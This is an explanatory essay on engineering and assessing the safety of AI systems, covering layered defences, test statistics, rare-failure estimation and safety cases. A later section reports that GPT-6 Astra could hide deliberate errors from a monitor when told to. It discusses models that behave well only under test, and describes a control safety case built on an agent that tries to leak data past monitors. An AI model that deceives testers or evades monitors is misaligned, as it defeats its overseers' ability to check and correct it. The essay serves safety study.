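In late 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that none of the company or national AI safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or layered defences. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Practice has since changed somewhat. For example, OpenAI has monitors for GPT-6 Astra.

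### From error to loss

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as being in one of four states: working, in error, in a safe state, or causing a loss. Engineers can intervene at several points:

1. They can make it less likely that a working system goes into error.
2. They can correct an error before it interrupts the service.
3. If the error gets worse, they can bring the system to a safe state, where it does little or no harm, and restart it from there.
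4. If there is a loss anyway, they can have a recovery plan ready.

Better training mainly helps with the first of these. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers of critical AI systems to plan for the others as well, ideally with guards and several layers of defence.

### An agent that can delete records

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to remove duplicates from a database of a million customer records. The worst likely mistake is that it misunderstands an instruction and permanently erases records the company needs. The company could add four layers of protection:

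- **Limited permissions:** The agent can delete at most 100 records an hour and cannot touch payment records or backups.
- **Reversible actions:** Deleted records go to a holding area for 30 days.
- **Confirmation:** A member of staff has to approve each batch before anything erases it for good.
- **Rollback:** Every night, a separate system copies the database and keeps the copy for 30 days.

| Layer | Severe failure that it makes minor | Failure that it misses |
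|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent tries to delete the whole database, but removes only 100 records before staff stop it | Wrong deletions within the limit, up to 2,400 a day |
| Reversible actions | The agent deletes 2,000 real customers, and staff restore them the next day | A wrong deletion that nobody notices for 30 days |
| Confirmation | The agent proposes erasing active customers, and the reviewer refuses | A reviewer who approves without looking, or a list that looks right |
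| Rollback | A software fault destroys the holding area, and staff restore last night's copy | An error older than the oldest copy |

In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a wrong deletion puts the system in an error state, which the holding area lets staff correct. Pausing the agent brings the system to a safe state. Permanent erasure is a loss, and the nightly copies are the plan for recovering from it.

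Limited permissions are the strongest layer, because the protection they give doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about civil nuclear reactors, which cannot explode like a bomb because the core does not contain enough fissile material. That physical limit is a stronger argument for safety than a calculation showing that such an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, an agent with no access to payment records cannot delete them, however badly it misunderstands its instructions. But the company can't remove every dangerous permission, because deleting records is the agent's job.

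It is easy to overrate confirmation prompts as a safeguard. The Therac-25's operators learned to dismiss its frequent halts. Reviewers who get 200 approval requests a day from an agent will probably pick up the same habit, which is a reason to ask only before actions that nobody can undo. Reviewers also need to see what might be wrong. A request to erase 100 duplicates should list each record beside its supposed duplicate, because "Erase 100 duplicates?" alone gives the reviewer nothing to check.

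Restoring a record does not always undo the harm. If a hospital's AI agent deletes the record of a patient's penicillin allergy in the morning and a doctor prescribes penicillin that afternoon, restoring a backup in the evening is too late. Designers therefore have to ask whether they can reverse an action's effects on people as well as on the database.

### When layers fail together

Suppose one batch in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, the reviewer misses one mistake in ten, and the backup fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the company permanently loses records it needs about once in 10 million batches. But if the backup mirrors every permanent erasure, any mistake that gets past the reviewer also destroys the copy. The loss then happens once in 100,000 batches, 100 times as often.

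Another, less obvious weakness of all four layers is that someone has to notice a mistake in time. Suppose that a few times a day, the agent confuses two customers with the same name and deletes one of their records. It stays well within its limit, and the records look like duplicates to the reviewer. The first customer complains after ten weeks. By then the record and every copy that contained it have left the holding area. This is a latent failure and, as with the backup pump, the remedy is frequent checks. For example, staff could compare a random sample of deleted records with the original paperwork every week.

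A second AI model could check the first one's work, but it might make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that independently developed components make a system more reliable, but they say the improvement is very hard to estimate because engineers cannot simply assume that the components fail independently.

In the 2026 break-ins, network restrictions protected Hugging Face's main database after other defences had failed, but badly set-up test environments let Claude models reach real organisations. A few incidents are not enough to establish how often such layers work in everyday use. A company's own logs may not be enough either, because they record how many actions a guard blocked but not how many harmful ones it missed.

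### The eight steps and Guaranteed Safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the engineering of critical systems in eight steps and use those steps to assess "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Britain's research agency ARIA has a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

Guaranteed Safe AI aims to give strong, quantitative guarantees about what an AI system will do, and has three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* formally defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. Before the database carries out a command from the record-deleting agent, the verifier might have to prove that the command would leave every active customer with a complete record.

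| Step | Example for the record-deleting agent | In Guaranteed Safe AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The database, its users and the programs that rely on it | Yes, as the world model |
| 2. State what the system must do | Remove duplicate records | No |
| 3. Look for hazards | Two customers can have the same name | No |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Never erase an active customer's only record | Yes, as the specification |
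| 5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards | Does the company need any records of former customers? | No |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | Deletion limits, a holding area and approvals | No |
| 7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements | Test or prove that no command can break the rule | Yes, as the verifier |
| 8. Make the overall case that it is safe | A written argument that outsiders can challenge | No |

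Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three of the eight steps. They accept that the others may be implicit, but want explicit attention to steps 3, 5 and 8, which they consider the most important, difficult and failure-prone.

Their main evidence comes from aviation. They say no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though manufacturers rely mostly on code reviews and testing and use very little formal proof. They trace the accidents to step 5, where the requirements didn't cover a hazard, and sometimes to earlier steps. Their example is the MAX, where nobody had properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Leveson draws the same conclusion about software accidents in general.

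The comparison with aviation may be a little unfair to Guaranteed Safe AI. Verification seldom fails in aviation partly because engineers understand how their software works. They do not understand learned models in this way, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves list verification among the difficult steps for AI. A working verifier would provide something AI engineers lack, even if it left the hardest part of safety engineering undone.

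### Specifying harm in an open world

A guarantee covers only the harms in the specification. If the specification protects only active customers' records, a perfectly verified agent could still erase a former customer's record that the company needs as evidence in a lawsuit. The company could add a rule about lawsuits, but might then discover that it also needed old records for a tax audit.

A database is still a fairly easy case, because software with known rules controls what each command does. The National Academies point out that in computer vision it is unclear how to specify even that an image contains a car. A rule against hitting cars would therefore depend on a learned model to recognise them, and that model will make errors. Researchers can prove that some models resist certain small changes to an image, but their methods do not yet work for large neural networks.

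Many AI systems also operate in open worlds, where they will meet objects or diseases that were not in their training data. They need to detect these, but a model tends to learn only the features it needed in training, so it may miss what makes a new object different. The National Academies recommend that systems act cautiously when sensing is uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may also help it recognise the object. Developers then need to collect data on new cases and retrain the system.

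Because nuclear engineers cannot list every possible disaster, they define "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and build the plant to withstand them. A plant that survives the largest wave should also survive smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to find a set of events that covers enough of what could happen to an AI system, because the possibilities vary in so many ways.

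Limits on what a system can do avoid part of this problem. The cap of 100 deletions an hour restricts the damage whether the cause is a misunderstood instruction, a software bug or something nobody has thought of. Such limits suit tasks where harm grows with the number of actions, but they offer little protection where a single action, such as a wrong drug recommendation, can kill.

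## How can anyone show that a severe failure is rare enough?

Testing can show that a failure is uncommon, but it usually can't show that a severe failure is rare enough. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 340,000 years without a failure. Researchers have found ways to learn more from fewer tests, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to check. Assessors therefore have to combine test results with other reasons to trust a system. A safety case sets out those reasons so that others can challenge them.

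### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a system has the same probability p of failing in every test, and that the tests are independent. The probability of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p would make a clean record less than 5% likely, testers who see a clean record can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

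Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but testers would need more tests to show it.

The FAA's limit for each kind of catastrophic failure in an aeroplane is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Even a fleet of 5,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years. A single failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start again.

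### Can engineers avoid such long tests?

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered some alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults and predict future reliability from the trend. They found that this still takes far too much testing when the target is so demanding.

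Another approach was to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one could take over if the other failed. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one version's failures also affect the other, they fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could show that the versions were independent enough.

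In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what a reasonable person should believe after a program runs through a test without failing. For someone with no strong prior opinion, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a chance of about t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%. Anyone who concludes from such a test that the program will run for a billion hours must be relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with evidence from good engineering practice and the system's structure helps, but not enough to establish such high reliability.

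Neither paper shows that software can't be this reliable, only that nobody can establish it in these ways before using the software.

The same arithmetic is a problem for self-driving cars, even though people tolerate far more deaths on the road than in the air. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much test driving a company would need. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, the company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers and regulators would also need other methods.

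### A billion queries a day

A company can test a chatbot much faster than a car, but people also use it far more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that language models receive billions of queries every day. At that volume, even a very small failure rate produces regular failures.

| Failure rate per query | Average number of failures | Clean test queries needed to show it |
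|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 a day | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 a day | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 a day | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 every 1,000 days | 3 trillion |

If the chatbot fails once a day on average, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day and a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in a week. To have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a failure, it would need a failure rate below about 1 in 7 trillion queries. Showing that by random testing would take as many queries as it receives in 58 years.

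A dangerous answer does not always cause harm, because the user may ignore it. If one dangerous answer in 1,000 led to a death, a rate of one such answer in a billion queries would mean a death about every three years. But the developer would have to estimate not only how often the model gives dangerous answers but also how people respond to them, which is harder to test.

### Searching for failures

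Testers can find rare failures with less effort by looking where they are most likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. With random testing, the researchers would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, more than they had used to train the agent.

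They trained a second network on the agent's failures from earlier in training, when it fell more often, to predict how likely a fall was from any starting position. They then generated many positions, tried the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent fell. Finding a fall typically took 33 attempts instead of 110,000. For the driving agent, finding a failure took 5 attempts instead of 1,000.

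Finding a failure does not show how common failures are. To estimate the rate, the researchers used importance sampling, in which testers try dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and then give each failure in those situations less weight. Suppose one car journey in 1,000 is on ice, and testers simulate 10,000 journeys, half of them on ice. That is 500 times the normal share, so each crash on ice counts as 1/500 of a crash. If the car crashes 50 times on ice and never elsewhere, the estimate is 0.1 crashes in 10,000 journeys, or 1 in 100,000. If the testers had simulated 10,000 journeys with the normal share of ice, they would probably have seen no crashes.

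For the standing agent, this method needed 15,000 attempts to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the guided tests, the researchers chose a version over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen with random testing.

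The method depends on the final agent failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. When the researchers simply retried the exact situations that had caused failures in training, one agent trained to stand handled all of them but still fell in others. If the predictor rates a dangerous situation as safe, testers will seldom try it and will often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the testing needed. That protects against a poor predictor when failures are fairly common, but random tests are unlikely to find the very rare failures that made the predictor necessary.

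### Forecasting from the worst cases

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet happened. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they added queries.

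Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, although the developer had tested only 1,000 queries and might not have seen any harmful answers.

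The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values from very different processes follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and fitted it to the ten riskiest queries in each test.

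They tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. A forecast that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. Across all their settings, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

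Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, such as a statement about which household products make chlorine gas. This took little computation, but it missed answers that gave the same information in other words. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Ten data points are a weak basis for forecasting over a millionfold increase, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones. The researchers assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

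Angell and colleagues later found a more efficient way to measure the probability of any harmful answer. They changed a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would have given the harmful ones. The results generally matched those of direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But even with a 20-fold reduction, demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take 150 million tests.

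Their results also show how misleading it can be to test each request only once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when the researchers asked once. When they collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Small changes in wording mattered too. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording, out of 25, most likely to get a harmful answer. A developer who tested only the original wording would have greatly underestimated the risk.

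Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test than the earlier one, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large. They also split the rewordings at random, so many in the second group probably closely resembled ones in the first. The study covered small models that answered one message at a time, and another AI model judged most of the harm.

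### Estimating risk from inside a model

Both approaches described so far depend on producing some failures, if only from a weaker or altered model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate a failure's probability without producing one. They studied how often random text would lead tiny language models, with one to four layers, to predict a particular word or word fragment. They first measured these probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

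One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and applied importance sampling. A second group used only the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The more successful method in the second group split each recorded pattern of activity into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,000 real patterns into over four billion artificial ones, enough to include some very rare combinations.

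The calculation is right only if the two parts vary independently. For example, somebody could estimate how often a harbour floods, without waiting for a flood, by multiplying the chance of a very high tide by the chance of a very strong wind. The estimate will be wrong if storms tend to cause both.

The searches gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton still think internal methods are worth developing because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but anyone can easily estimate that string's probability by treating the output as random.

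In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same models. For the rarest outputs, the searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. The earlier study had used the true probabilities to adjust such estimates before scoring them, but a real developer would not know those probabilities. The method that recombined internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

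Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, only one in a billion reaches the ninth. Its estimates were less biased overall but varied more from one output to another. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, the older method that overestimated did better. A safety assessor might reasonably prefer it, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed disaster.

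Parulekar and Liu warn that their method provides diagnostic evidence and does not certify that a model is safe. The method may also count patterns of activity that no real text could produce. Mathematical work such as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) replaces sampling with calculations that follow activity through a network layer by layer, but it deals with simple networks that have random weights. Nobody has shown that any of these internal methods works on a large chatbot, let alone on an agent that does harm through a long series of actions.

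### What if a model behaves differently when tested?

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. More tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. If an AI model can recognise a test and behaves well only then, even a million passes provide almost no evidence of how it will behave in real use.

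The methods for finding rare failures offer limited protection against a model that hides deliberate errors without being told to. This is a practical concern because GPT-6 Astra could usually hide such errors from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. A predictor trained on earlier versions of a model will miss deception that the model learned late in training. A forecast based on the riskiest test queries will be too low if the model treats real queries differently. Angell and colleagues also acknowledge that a capable enough model might do harm in ways that the AI judge misses.

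Wu and Hilton suggest testing the model on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything it could encounter in real use. Developers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that distribution. They would need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident, and a far better estimation method than any that exists.

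Developers can also make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests, and keep monitoring the model after release. Monitoring does not require imitating real use, but it may detect a severe failure only after the harm has begun.

### What a safety case adds

No single test can show that a severe failure is rare enough, so engineers in several industries write safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, divide them into claims, arguments and evidence. For the AI agent that removes duplicate customer records, the main claim might be that it will never permanently erase an active customer's only record. The argument could be that deleted records stay in a holding area for 30 days and that staff will notice any mistake within that time. The evidence would include tests of the holding area and records of how quickly staff found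 earlier mistakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the case to record doubts, which they call "defeaters". For example, a customer might not complain until ten weeks after a wrong deletion. The company must either answer this doubt, perhaps by checking deleted records every week, or openly accept the remaining risk. The doubt stays in the document either way, so a later reviewer can judge the answer.

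They would also separate what a test measured from what the company wants to conclude. If the agent makes 10,000 test deletions without a mistake, then by the rule of three it might still make up to 3 mistakes in every 10,000, or about five a week at 2,400 deletions a day. To apply even that limit to real use, the company would have to argue that the test records resemble the real ones.

A safety case should state separately how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that judgement. Suppose they are 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 10,000 hours. The 5% chance of being wrong then contributes an average of five failures per million hours, 5,000 times the rate they claimed. Better evidence for the original claim would reduce this risk far more than tightening the claim to one failure in 10 billion hours.

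Safety cases can fail badly when the people writing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in safety cases, and suggest that critics write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe.

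They say assessors should accept a case only when no new information they can think of would change their minds. This is a very high standard, and no frontier model seems likely to meet it soon, because people understand so little about how such models work. The standard is more realistic for a narrow claim about a simple guard.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, published in October 2025, is one of the closest examples of such an argument for a real frontier model. It considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The argument relied partly on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but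 not with all the reasoning. This disagreement is useful because a conclusion that is correct for one model but weakly argued may not hold for the next. The report also gives no number for the risk, so readers cannot compare it with a limit like the FAA's.

OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra has some of the same parts. It claims that the safeguards are sufficient, supports this with test results, and records a doubt about the alignment tests. But it doesn't state a limit on the remaining risk, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

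Some researchers would rather not rely on a model's good intentions. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, describes an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak secret data. Testers build a version that does try, and the company measures how often its monitors and restrictions stop it. This partly addresses the problem of a model that behaves well only in tests, because the testers make it misbehave. The case still depends on the testers bringing out the model's full abilities and on the protections working as well in real use as in the tests. The paper is a sketch for a hypothetical agent, so it does not show that a company could support those claims for a real one.

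Bloomfield and Rushby find that people who apply safety cases to AI are often not sceptical enough. They also point out that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A developer can argue that its model will not help to build a biological weapon, but cannot show in advance that the model is safe for calculating drug doses in a particular hospital. Whoever builds the hospital's system has to make that case, using whatever evidence the developer will share.
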